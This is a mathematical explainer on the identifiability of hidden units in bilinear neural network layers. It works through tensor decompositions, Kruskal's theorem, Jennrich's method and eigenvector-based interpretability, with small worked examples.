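# Does the function of a bilinear layer determine its hidden units?

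## What a bilinear layer computes and what identified hidden units would mean

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that takes two linear projections of its input, multiplies them entry by entry, and maps the products linearly to its output:

f(x) = P(Wx ⊙ Vx).

Here x is a vector of d inputs, W and V are R × d matrices, P is an m × R matrix, and ⊙ stands for entrywise multiplication. No other nonlinearity enters. Row h of W, row h of V and column h of P together make up one hidden unit. With the names w_h, v_h and p_h for these three vectors, the layer is a sum over its units:

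f(x) = Σ_h p_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x).

Each unit computes two numbers from the input, multiplies them, and adds the product to the m outputs in the proportions p_h. The number of units, R, is the hidden width. Suppose someone knows the output of such a layer for every possible input but does not know its weights. Whether they can work out the hidden units depends on the numbers of inputs, outputs and units, and sometimes on the particular weights.

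The layer belongs to the family of gated linear units, or GLUs. In a GLU, one of the two projections first passes through a nonlinear function, originally a sigmoid, and so acts as a gate on the other. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits Dauphin and colleagues with the GLU and with the variant that omits the gate's nonlinearity, which they called bilinear and traced to Mnih and Hinton. Shazeer tested several variants as the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which process each position of a text separately. Each layer had 768 inputs. A GLU has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer gave the GLU variants 2,048 hidden units and the ordinary layers 3,072 to keep the parameter count the same. After 524,288 training steps, the bilinear version reached a log-perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) of 1.648, compared with 1.677 for the standard ReLU layer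 and 1.636 for SwiGLU, a GLU with a smooth gate. Well-known model families such as LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma use gates with a nonlinearity, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026). The purely bilinear layer appears mainly in research models.

Bilinear layers appeal to interpretability researchers, who try to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs, because they are algebraically simpler than layers with elementwise activation functions. In a ReLU layer, which sets negative values to zero, one has to run the network on an input to learn which units are active, and the effect of one input feature depends on all the others at once. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that a bilinear layer's output is a sum over pairs of input features. If the input is a mixture of two feature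 directions, for example, the sum has four terms, one for each ordered pair. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this to read input patterns directly off the weights of image classifiers and small language models, without running any data through the network. These patterns were eigenvectors computed separately for each output direction, not the layer's own hidden units. In their training runs, bilinear layers matched the loss of SwiGLU-type layers at equal training time and did marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data.

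### The weight tensor and the function tensor

All the weights of the layer combine into one three-way array, the weight tensor:

T = Σ_h p_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ v_h.

The symbol ⊗ denotes the outer product. The entry of p ⊗ w ⊗ v at position (k, i, j) is the k-th entry of p times the i-th entry of w times the j-th entry of v. T has size m × d × d, with one d × d matrix T_k for each output k. The k-th output of the layer is xᵀT_k x.

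For example, let layer A have two inputs, s and t, two outputs and two hidden units. The first unit has w = (1, 2), v = (1, 1) and p = (1, 0), so it multiplies s + 2t by s + t and adds the result to output 1 only. The second has w = (0, 1), v = (1, −2) and p = (1, 2), so it multiplies t by s − 2t and adds the result once to output 1 and twice to output 2. At the input (3, 1), the products are 5 × 4 = 20 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the outputs are 21 and 2.

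The matrix wvᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) for the first unit, and rows (0, 0) and (1, −2) for the second. Adding these matrices, weighted by p, gives T_1 with rows (1, 1) and (3, 0), and T_2 with rows (0, 0) and (2, −4). The layer's first output is therefore s² + 4st, and its second is 2st − 4t².

The 4 in the first output is the sum of two entries of T_1, the 1 in the upper right corner and the 3 in the lower left. One multiplies st and the other ts, which are the same number, so only their sum affects the output. Any square matrix T_k is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(T_k + T_kᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(T_k − T_kᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Pearce and colleagues show that the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero.

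What remains is the function tensor, the array of symmetric parts S_k = ½(T_k + T_kᵀ). For layer A, S_1 has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), and S_2 has rows (0, 1) and (1, −4). Two layers with the same function tensor compute the same function. The converse holds as well: Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, obtain it from polarisation, the classical one-to-one correspondence between symmetric tensors and homogeneous polynomials. For a quadratic q(x) = xᵀSx the step is short, since

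q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y) = 2xᵀSy.

Taking x and y to be the i-th and j-th coordinate vectors gives twice the (i, j) entry of S. The first output of layer A is 5 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), and half of 5 − 1 − 0 is 2, which matches the off-diagonal entry of S_1. The outputs at d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen inputs are enough to compute the whole function tensor, which is all that the function determines about the weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the result to compare networks through their weights. They symmetrise the weight tensors first, because two layers with different weight tensors may compute the same function.

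A layer with biases, P((Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c)), is a bilinear layer with one more input that always equals 1, where b becomes an extra column of W and c an extra column of V. Statements about bilinear layers with d inputs therefore apply to it with d + 1 in place of d.

### Hidden units as terms of a decomposition

A rank-one term is a tensor of the form p ⊗ w ⊗ v, where p, w and v are nonzero vectors. A CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, so the weights of a bilinear layer are a CP decomposition of its weight tensor, with one term per hidden unit. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* that, unlike the rank of a matrix, this number can exceed the dimensions of the array. This matters for transformers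 because their layers usually have more hidden units than inputs. Computing the rank is NP-hard, which Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) list among the main drawbacks of the CP format in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*.

For matrices, a decomposition of this kind is far from unique. If M = AB and the inner dimension is R, then M = (AG)(G⁻¹B) for every invertible R × R matrix G. When R is 2 or more, this gives a large continuous family of decompositions. The same is true of a network of two linear layers in a row, so its function does not determine which hidden coordinates it uses. For tensors with three or more modes, however, the CP decomposition is unique under mild conditions, up to the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors inside each term. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) defines this property as essential uniqueness.

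In the bilinear layer, the entrywise product is an obstacle to the matrix trick. If we mix two hidden coordinates before the multiplication, the product (a + a′)(b + b′) contains the cross terms ab′ and a′b, which neither unit computed before and which P cannot directly remove. But the cross terms are quadratic in x, and other units might cancel them, so this obstacle does not by itself prove uniqueness.

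Proofs rely on the Kruskal rank, or k-rank, a stricter measure of independence than ordinary rank. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every k of its columns are linearly independent. A matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) has rank 2 but k-rank 1, because the first and third columns are proportional. If the third column were (1, 1) instead, the k-rank would be 2.

Some changes to the weights leave the function alone whatever the numbers are. These are the trivial changes:

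- putting the units in a different order;
- rescaling the three vectors of a unit by factors whose product is one;
- swapping w_h with v_h.

A GLU with a nonlinear gate allows fewer changes to its weights that preserve its function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes reordering the units and rescaling the ungated projection while leaving the gate unchanged. In a bilinear layer neither projection is the gate, so both can be rescaled and the two can be swapped. The swap also shows that the weight tensor contains information that the function does not. Swapping the two input vectors of layer A's first unit changes T_1 to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 0) but leaves S_1 the same.

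### When the units are identified

The hidden units of a layer are identified when every layer of the same width that computes the same function has the same units, up to trivial changes. The definition requires equal width because a layer with one more unit can always compute the same function by splitting an existing unit into two copies with the same w_h and v_h and dividing p_h between them in any proportion.

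Layer A fails the test. Layer B has the same width and different units:

| Unit | w | v | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| A, second | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 2) |
| B, first | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| B, second | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | (0, 2) |

Layer B multiplies s by s + 4t for its first output and doubles t(s − 2t) for its second. These outputs equal s² + 4st and 2st − 4t², so layer B computes the same function as layer A. No trivial change turns one layer into the other, because layer A has a unit that feeds both outputs, while in layer B each output has its own unit. Infinitely many other layers also compute this function, because for every positive number c the expression (s² + 4st) + c(2st − 4t²) splits into two real linear factors and can serve as the first unit.

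The weight tensor of layer A, however, has an essentially unique CP decomposition. Its w vectors, v vectors and p vectors each form a matrix of k-rank 2, which is just enough for Kruskal's theorem, the classical sufficient condition for uniqueness. Layer B has a different weight tensor with the same symmetric part, so there is no contradiction. In the function tensor, a hidden unit appears as p_h ⊗ ½(w_h v_hᵀ + v_h w_hᵀ). Unless w_h and v_h are parallel, the matrix in this expression has rank two, so the unit is not a rank-one term and a theorem about rank-one terms does not carry over directly.

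Most results concern generic weights, meaning all weights outside some set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability one, but trained weights are not drawn this way and may well fall in the exceptional set. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) mentions weight matrices with collinear rows as an example of what generic statements exclude. For the related networks it studies, the paper also distinguishes functions with a single set of parameters, up to trivial changes, from functions with finitely many. Similarly, a bilinear layer's function is finitely identified if it has only finitely many sets of hidden units, up to trivial changes. Layer A's function has infinitely many, so it is not even finitely identified.

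Interpretability researchers usually approach this question using the idea of a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, makes the coordinate directions different from all others. If nothing does, one can apply an invertible matrix to the representation and its inverse to the weights that take it as input, and the model computes the same function in different coordinates. The paper adds that a privileged basis does not guarantee that meaningful features line up with it. Likewise, identified units may be the only possible ones and still have no meaning a person would recognise.

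The hidden layer of a bilinear layer has a privileged basis by the architectural criterion, because the entrywise product acts on each coordinate separately. Layers A and B both meet this criterion but compute the same function with different hidden units, so the criterion is too weak to decide whether the function determines the units. Training may also favour particular coordinates. The residual stream, the shared vector through which a transformer's layers communicate, has no privileged basis in theory. Yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found a few coordinates with extreme values in a trained model with 200 million parameters, and their experiments suggested, though not conclusively, that the Adam optimiser was the cause. Training may likewise favour some hidden units over others that would compute the same function equally well,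 but this preference would come from how the weights were trained and cannot be recovered from the function.

If a bilinear layer's function tensor determines its hidden units up to trivial changes, those units are part of what the layer computes. Otherwise, they are one of many possible descriptions of the function, and a finding such as "the second unit feeds both outputs" is true of layer A's weights but not of the function it computes.

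## A layer with one output

With a single output, each vector p_h is just a number, which can be absorbed into w_h. The layer then computes

f(x) = Σ_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x) = xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric d × d matrix, the only slice of the function tensor. Such a function is a quadratic form, a polynomial whose terms all have degree two. If the layer has one hidden unit, that unit is identified, because a product of two linear factors can be factored in only one way, up to the order and scaling of the factors.

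With two units this is no longer true. Take a layer that computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with one unit for each product. For every number t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + t x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − t x₂).

The first product on the right contains an extra t x₂x₃, which the second product cancels. At t = 1, one unit multiplies x₁ + x₃ by x₂ and the other multiplies x₃ by x₄ − x₂. No trivial change turns the pair of units for one value of t into the pair for another, so the function is not even finitely identified.

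The example generalizes. If a, b, c and e are any linear functions of the input, then ab + ce = (a + tc)b + c(e − tb) for any number t, and in a wider layer one can apply this to any two units without changing the others. This achieves nothing when the two units are multiples of each other, but in that case one can use ab + ab = a(b + c) + a(b − c) for any linear function c. A one-output layer with at least two inputs and two units therefore never has identified units, whatever its weights. Units can be mixed because they all feed the same sum, so a second unit can cancel the cross terms.

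### How many units the function needs

If Q has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, the least number of hidden units that can compute f is max(p, q). Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019) proved in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* that max(p, q) is the lowest rank of any matrix, symmetric or not, that represents the quadratic form. A layer with R units gives a matrix Σ w_h v_hᵀ of rank at most R, and any matrix of rank R splits into R such terms, so the least number of units equals the lowest rank.

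To reach this number, we change coordinates so that the form becomes a sum of p squares minus a sum of q squares. One unit can compute a positive and a negative square together, since y² − z² = (y + z)(y − z). The remaining squares all have the same sign and take one unit each.

A layer with fewer than max(p, q) units cannot compute f. Suppose p is at least q and a layer computes f with r < p units. The inputs at which every w_h·x is zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − r, and f is zero on all of it. But f is also positive at every nonzero point of some p-dimensional subspace. The two dimensions add up to more than d, so the subspaces share a nonzero vector, at which f would have to be both zero and positive.

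For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the eigenvalues of Q are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the minimum is two units. The form x² + y² + z² has three positive eigenvalues and needs three units. With complex weights it would need only two, one for x² + y² = (x + iy)(x − iy) and one for z². The minimum with complex weights is half the rank of Q, rounded up, as *Robust Radical Sylvester-Gallai Theorem for Quadratics* (2022) explains. Trained layers have real weights, so their minimum also depends on the signs of the eigenvalues.

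A layer's function can need fewer units than its weight tensor does. Hladík and colleagues give the example of the d × d upper triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal and twos above it. This matrix has full rank, so any layer with this weight tensor must have at least d units. But its symmetric part is the matrix of all ones, so the function is (x₁ + … + x_d)², which a single unit can compute.

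### How large the freedom is

Suppose that 2R ≤ d and that the units are in general position, meaning here that the 2R vectors w_h and v_h are linearly independent. The numbers y_h = w_h·x and z_h = v_h·x can then serve as coordinates, and the function is

f = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_R z_R.

Each product is a difference of two squares, so Q has R positive and R negative eigenvalues, and no layer with fewer than R units computes f.

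Any other set of R units that computes f must also have linearly independent input vectors, since Q has rank 2R, and these vectors span the same space as the old ones. Some invertible linear map therefore takes the old coordinates to the new ones and preserves the quadratic form. Conversely, every linear map that preserves the form produces another set of R units that computes f.

To find the size of this family, one counts the maps. A 2R × 2R matrix has 4R² entries. Preserving the form imposes one equation for each independent entry of a symmetric matrix of that size, R(2R + 1) in all, which leaves R(2R − 1) dimensions. R of these only rescale w_h against v_h within a unit, which is a trivial change. Reordering and swapping are discrete and take away no dimensions. What remains is

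R(2R − 1) − R = 2R(R − 1).

*Real Rank Geometry of Ternary Forms* (Michałek, Moon et al., 2016) proves a closely related result for sums of squares: the linear maps that preserve a quadratic form generate all its shortest decompositions into positive and negative squares.

For two units the dimension is 4. Each of the four directions adds t times one factor of the second unit to one factor of the first, then corrects the second unit to cancel the cross term. There are R(R − 1)/2 pairs of units with four directions each, so the total is again 2R(R − 1). Two of the four directions, including the one in the opening example, also leave the weight tensor unchanged. With one output the weight tensor is a matrix, and these two directions come from the ordinary freedom in factoring a matrix. The other two change the weight tensor but not its symmetric part, as in (x₁ + t x₄)x₂ + (x₃ − t x₂)x₄. Half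 of the freedom therefore exists because the function fixes only the symmetric part of the weight tensor.

One can check the formula by counting parameters. A unit has 2d − 1 of them once rescaling is removed, and the function has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. For layers with exactly twice as many inputs as units, the numbers are:

| Units (R) | Inputs (d) | Parameters of the units | Coefficients of the function | Dimension of the freedom |
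|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 16 | 32 | 1,008 | 528 | 480 |
| 256 | 512 | 261,888 | 131,328 | 130,560 |

At 256 units, the function leaves almost half of the parameters undetermined. Widening the layer without adding inputs gives the function no more coefficients to constrain them, so each extra unit generically adds all 2d − 1 of its parameters to the number left undetermined.

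### Eigenvectors in place of hidden units

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, analyse bilinear layers without using the hidden units at all. They start from a direction u in the output space, such as the direction that determines a classifier's score for one class. Contracting the function tensor with u means multiplying each slice S_k by the number u_k and adding the results. This gives a single symmetric matrix, Q = Σ_k u_k S_k, which describes the layer's output along u. The second step is to diagonalise it:

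Q = Σ_i λ_i e_i e_iᵀ, so u·f(x) = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)².

The spectral theorem guarantees that Q has real eigenvalues λ_i and orthogonal unit eigenvectors e_i. For an input x, the output along u is exactly the sum of the terms λ_i(e_i · x)². Each term has the form of a hidden unit whose two input vectors are both e_i, and no term combines different eigenvectors, so one can examine the terms separately. Keeping the k terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best rank-k approximation to Q. Pearce and colleagues obtained their image patterns for digits with this decomposition, and *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) also bases its separation of a layer's computations on the orthogonal eigenvectors.

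Eigenvectors differ from hidden units even in a layer with only one unit. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that the symmetric matrix of a single unit splits into a signed sum of two squares. For example, the function 2xy has one identified unit, which multiplies x by y up to a constant, but its eigendecomposition is ½(x + y)² − ½(x − y)².

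There are many other ways to write a function as a sum of signed squares. For x² − y², Michałek and colleagues give the family

x² − y² = (x cosh α + y sinh α)² − (x sinh α + y cosh α)²,

which holds for every real α. One member is ((5x + 3y)/4)² − ((3x + 5y)/4)². The two directions in the formula, (cosh α, sinh α) and (sinh α, cosh α), have dot product sinh 2α, which is zero only when α = 0. The eigendecomposition is therefore the one member of the family whose directions are orthogonal. The other members compute the same function just as exactly, so it is the demand for orthogonality that picks out the eigenvectors.

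Orthogonality also depends on the scale of the inputs. If we replace the second input of 2xy with z = 2y, the function becomes xz, and its eigendecomposition is ¼(x + z)² − ¼(x − z)². In the original inputs, the directions are now x + 2y and x − 2y instead of x + y and x − y, although the hidden unit still multiplies the same two quantities. Orthogonality also does not determine the eigenvectors when an eigenvalue is repeated. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the eigenvalue ½ occurs twice, and rotating its two eigenvectors within their plane gives another valid pair.

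A version of this ambiguity was known in neuroscience, where quadratic forms are used to model how neurons respond to stimuli. *Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) showed that the neural network corresponding to such a form is unique only up to an arbitrary orthogonal transformation of its excitatory and inhibitory subunits. The maps in the family for x² − y² are orthogonal only at α = 0, so the others add to this ambiguity.

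A practical advantage of the eigendecomposition is that, once the input coordinates are fixed and the eigenvalues are distinct, any two layers with the same function have the same eigenvectors, up to sign, however different their hidden units. But *Weight-based Decomposition* warns that requiring the eigenvectors to be orthogonal may split one feature among several of them, or make an eigenvector intelligible only together with others. In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest dropping the constraint by using sparse dictionary learning on the tensor.

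### The case for dispensing with hidden units

Some researchers don't consider it a loss that the hidden units are not identified. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues count the privileged basis of ordinary layers as an obstacle to interpretability, because it stops them from changing to a basis of features and makes linear combinations of neurons hard to work with. They prefer bilinear layers because linear algebra applies to the whole tensor, and the decomposition they choose is fully equivalent to the original computation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly require any measure of similarity between networks to give the same score whether one neuron implements a mechanism or many neurons implement it together.

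*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) presents the idea in general terms. It treats a model's input-output behaviour as fixed but lets the interpreter choose how to decompose the model into parts, preferring whichever decomposition is easiest to understand. The paper compares this to logic programming, where a programmer may change how a program runs as long as its logic stays the same. A decomposition is acceptable only if its explanation is detailed enough to reconstruct what each part it describes does.

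Experiments also offer some support. Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct a language model's internal activations using quadratic functions called latents. When they compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. They conclude that finding the true decomposition matters less than finding an interpretable one. But these latents are the outputs of a bilinear layer, not its hidden units. Mixing them by an orthogonal matrix leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so apart from the sparsity penalty and any limits on the latents' form, little determined which latents the autoencoders learned. When we ask which hidden units could compute a given function, all the outputs are already fixed.

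For a single output, the argument for dispensing with hidden units is sound, since the function really does leave them open. It does not carry over to layers with several outputs, because the same units must then account for all of them. Suppose the layer that computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has a second output, x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄, made from the same two units. After the rewriting from the opening example, the second output becomes

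(x₁ + t x₃)x₂ + 2x₃(x₄ − t x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ − t x₂x₃,

which is wrong unless t = 0.

No other rewriting works either. The two outputs are linearly independent, so in any two-unit layer that computes them, each unit's product must be a combination of the outputs, with the form a x₁x₂ + b x₃x₄. If a and b are both nonzero, this form has two positive and two negative eigenvalues, and a single unit cannot compute it. Each unit must therefore compute a multiple of x₁x₂ or of x₃x₄, so the units are identified. A second output is not always enough to identify the units. Layer A also had two outputs, but with only two inputs, a single unit could compute infinitely many combinations of those outputs.

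Diagonalising the first output alone leaves out the second output, which is needed to settle the question here. Contracting with the direction (2, −1) isolates x₁x₂, and (−1, 1) isolates x₃x₄, but one can find these directions only by considering both outputs together. The eigenvectors of a single output are orthogonal, but Pearce and colleagues found that those of different digits can overlap considerably. *Weight-based Decomposition* shows how to write the whole tensor in terms of such eigenvectors, with up to d terms for each output direction. For ten class scores and 300 inputs, this can require 3,000 terms, while the digit models in that paper had 300 hidden units.

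This doesn't count against the similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which compares functions and doesn't need hidden units. But where the outputs together identify the units, a mechanism can be spread over more neurons only in a wider layer, because any nontrivial rearrangement within the same width would change the function.

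## A layer with two separate inputs

Some models multiply projections of two different inputs. In visual question answering, for example, low-rank bilinear pooling combines a vector x that describes an image with a vector y that describes a question about it. In its plainest form, the layer computes

f(x, y) = P(Wx ⊙ Vy) = Σ_h p_h (w_h·x)(v_h·y).

We take both inputs to have d entries. The weight tensor T is built as before, but the function now determines all of it. If x is the i-th coordinate vector and y is the j-th, output k equals the entry of T at position (k, i, j). With a shared input, we could measure only the sum of this entry and the one at (k, j, i). Two layers with separate inputs therefore compute the same function exactly when their weight tensors are equal. Every way of writing T as a sum of R rank-one terms gives a possible set of hidden units. Swapping w_h with v_h generally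 changes the function, so the only trivial changes left are reordering and rescaling.

Even with separate inputs, the function of a layer with one output and two or more hidden units does not determine those units. The layer's weight tensor is a single matrix, so the usual freedom in factoring a matrix remains. With several outputs, the same vectors w_h and v_h must produce several matrices at once, which can remove that freedom.

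### Jennrich's method

Layer A, the earlier example with two units, has a weight tensor with slices T_1, whose rows are (1, 1) and (3, 0), and T_2, whose rows are (0, 0) and (2, −4). With separate inputs x = (s, t) and y = (s′, t′), the layer's outputs are ss′ + st′ + 3ts′ and 2ts′ − 4tt′. Suppose we know only the two slices and want to find the units.

Both slices have the form

T_k = WᵀD_kV,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix that holds the k-th entry of each p vector. Here D_1 has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and D_2 has 0 and 2. Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, uses this formula to turn questions about tensors into questions about ordinary matrices. If we multiply one slice by the inverse of the other, V cancels:

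T_2T_1⁻¹ = Wᵀ(D_2D_1⁻¹)(Wᵀ)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is a diagonalisation, so the eigenvectors of T_2T_1⁻¹ are the vectors w_h, and each eigenvalue is the second entry of p_h divided by the first. For layer A, T_2T_1⁻¹ has rows (0, 0) and (−4, 2). Its eigenvectors are the layer's two w vectors, (1, 2) with eigenvalue 0 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue 2.

To find v and p for each unit, we multiply each slice on the left by (Wᵀ)⁻¹, which leaves D_kV. This gives rows (1, 1) and (1, −2) for T_1, and rows (0, 0) and (2, −4) for T_2. The first unit's rows are 1 and 0 times (1, 1), so v = (1, 1) and p = (1, 0). The second unit's rows are 1 and 2 times (1, −2), so v = (1, −2) and p = (1, 2).

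The calculation also proves that no other pair of units works. Any two-unit layer with the same slices satisfies the same equation, so its w vectors must be eigenvectors of the same matrix T_2T_1⁻¹. Because the eigenvalues differ, that matrix has only two eigenvector directions, and the remaining steps also have only one possible result. Layer A's units are therefore identified when its inputs are separate. Layer B computes the same function as layer A when the inputs are shared, but when they are separate its first output is ss′ + 4st′ and it computes a different function.

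The two eigenvalues are equal only if the two p vectors are parallel. T_2 is then a multiple of T_1, so the second output adds no information and the units are no more determined than with one output. If the eigenvalues are complex, no two-unit layer with real weights computes the function. For example, multiplying two complex numbers gives the outputs ss′ − tt′ and st′ + ts′. Here T_2T_1⁻¹ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues ±i, so a layer with real weights needs at least three units.

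The same method works for any number of units up to d. If there are more than two outputs, we choose two random output directions u and u′ and form the combinations T_u = Σ_k u_kT_k and T_u′. The eigenvalues are then the ratios (u′·p_h)/(u·p_h), which are all different with probability one unless two p vectors are parallel. With fewer than d units, T_u is not invertible, so one first restricts the inputs to the subspaces that the layer uses. The method therefore finds the units, and proves that they are identified, whenever

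- the w vectors are linearly independent;
- the v vectors are linearly independent;
- no two p vectors are parallel.

In *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, Koiran and Oliveira (2025) call the polynomial running time remarkable because tensor decomposition is NP-hard in general. Someone who has the weights can check the three conditions with ordinary rank calculations.

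### Kruskal's theorem

Jennrich's method needs linearly independent input vectors, so it stops at R = d. Joseph Kruskal's theorem of 1977 goes further. Let k_P, k_W and k_V be the k-ranks of the p, w and v vectors. The units are identified if

k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2.

The theorem, as Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) state it in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors*, also guarantees that the tensor has rank R, so no layer with fewer units computes the same function. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) proved in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that layers with fewer units cannot approximate the function arbitrarily closely either. This does not follow from the rank alone, because some tensors are limits of tensors of lower rank.

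The minimal case of Jennrich's method, with k-ranks R, R and 2, meets the condition with equality. The condition can also hold when there are more units than entries in either input. For example, with four entries in each input, four outputs and five units, all three k-ranks can be 4, which makes both sides of the inequality 12.

This layer is small enough to show why the theorem holds. For an output direction u,

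T_u = Σ_h (u·p_h) w_h v_hᵀ,

so a unit drops out of T_u when u is orthogonal to its p vector. If four or fewer units remain, their w vectors are linearly independent and so are their v vectors, so the rank of T_u equals the number of remaining units. If all five remain, four of them add up to a matrix of rank 4, and the fifth can lower the rank to 3 at most. A rank of 2 or less therefore means that at least three units have dropped out.

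Any three of the p vectors are linearly independent, so exactly one direction in the four-dimensional output space, up to scale, is orthogonal to all three. The five units form ten groups of three, which give ten different directions because no direction is orthogonal to four of the p vectors. T_u has rank 2 for each of these ten directions and higher rank for every other direction. Because T_u depends only on the function, one can in principle find the ten directions without knowing the units.

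Suppose another five-unit layer computes the same function. For any three of its units, there is a direction in which all three drop out. At most two units remain, so T_u has rank at most 2 and the direction must be one of the ten. Two groups of three cannot share a direction, because then at least four units would drop out and the rank would be at most 1. The ten groups therefore correspond one to one to the ten directions. Each unit belongs to six groups, so its p vector is orthogonal to six of the directions. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan) shows that only a vector parallel to one of the original p vectors is orthogonal to that many. The two layers therefore have the same p vectors, up to order and scale.

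In the direction where only units 1 and 2 remain, the columns of T_u span the plane containing w_1 and w_2. In the direction where only units 1 and 3 remain, the columns span the plane containing w_1 and w_3. The two planes meet in a single line, so w_1 must lie on that line in both layers. The rows of the same matrices restrict v_1 to a line in the same way.

For other sizes, one looks for directions in which T_u has rank at most R − k_P + 1. Kruskal's inequality is exactly the condition needed to conclude that at most that many units remain. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz base their proof on sets of such directions, which they call contraction varieties. Many earlier proofs, including Kruskal's own, relied on a combinatorial statement called the permutation lemma.

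### When the condition fails

Kruskal's inequality cannot be weakened, even by one. With two units, a total of 5 means that two vectors of one kind are parallel, and the units are then not identified. Suppose both units use the same w. The layer computes w·x times a sum that one can rewrite, for any number t, as

p_1(v_1·y) + p_2(v_2·y) = p_1((v_1 + t v_2)·y) + (p_2 − t p_1)(v_2·y).

The same rewriting works in a layer of any width that contains two units with parallel w vectors, and similar rewritings work for parallel v or p vectors. Derksen found an example for larger numbers of units in 2013, and *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018) reuses it. The example consists of rank-one terms that add up to zero, while any smaller selection of them is linearly independent. If there are 2R terms, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives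 two different sets of R units with the same weight tensor. Each set's k-ranks add up to 2R + 1.

However, a layer can fail Kruskal's condition and still have identified units. Consider four units that each feed an output of their own:

| Unit | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The last three w vectors lie in a plane, and so do the first three v vectors, so k_W and k_V are both 2. With k_P = 4, the total is 8, less than the 10 that Kruskal's theorem requires. The units are identified anyway. The four outputs are linearly independent, so each unit of another four-unit layer with the same function must compute a combination of them, with coefficients c_1 to c_4. The matrix of such a combination has rows c_1v_1, c_2v_2 + c_4v_4 and c_3v_3 + c_4v_4. A single unit can compute it only if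 these rows are all parallel, which happens only when three of the four coefficients are zero.

A condition found by Lovitz and Petrov covers this example. It uses ordinary ranks instead of k-ranks, and requires that for every group S of two or more units, the ranks of their p, w and v vectors add up to at least 2|S| + 2. In the example, the ranks add up to 10 for all four units, at least 8 for any three and 6 for any two, so the condition holds. Sivan (2026) shows in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* that every layer that satisfies Kruskal's condition also satisfies this one.

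Lovitz and Petrov's newer condition is also easier to check. Computing a k-rank is NP-hard, and the obvious method tests every subset of the vectors. Their condition also involves every subset, but Sivan points out that the quantity it tests, the sum of the ranks minus 2|S|, is submodular, which means that adding a unit to a larger group never increases the quantity by more than adding the same unit to a smaller group inside it. Standard algorithms can find the minimum of such a function in polynomial time. The search runs once for each pair of units, so a layer with 767 units needs 293,761 searches.

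### How wide the layer can be

For generic weights the k-ranks need no checking, since each is as large as the dimensions allow. If there are as many outputs as entries in each input (m = d) and at least d units, all three k-ranks equal d, and Kruskal's condition becomes

R ≤ (3d − 2)/2.

At d = 512 this gives 767 units. The range is smaller with fewer outputs. Koiran notes that for four outputs, Kruskal's theorem covers only up to d + 1 units.

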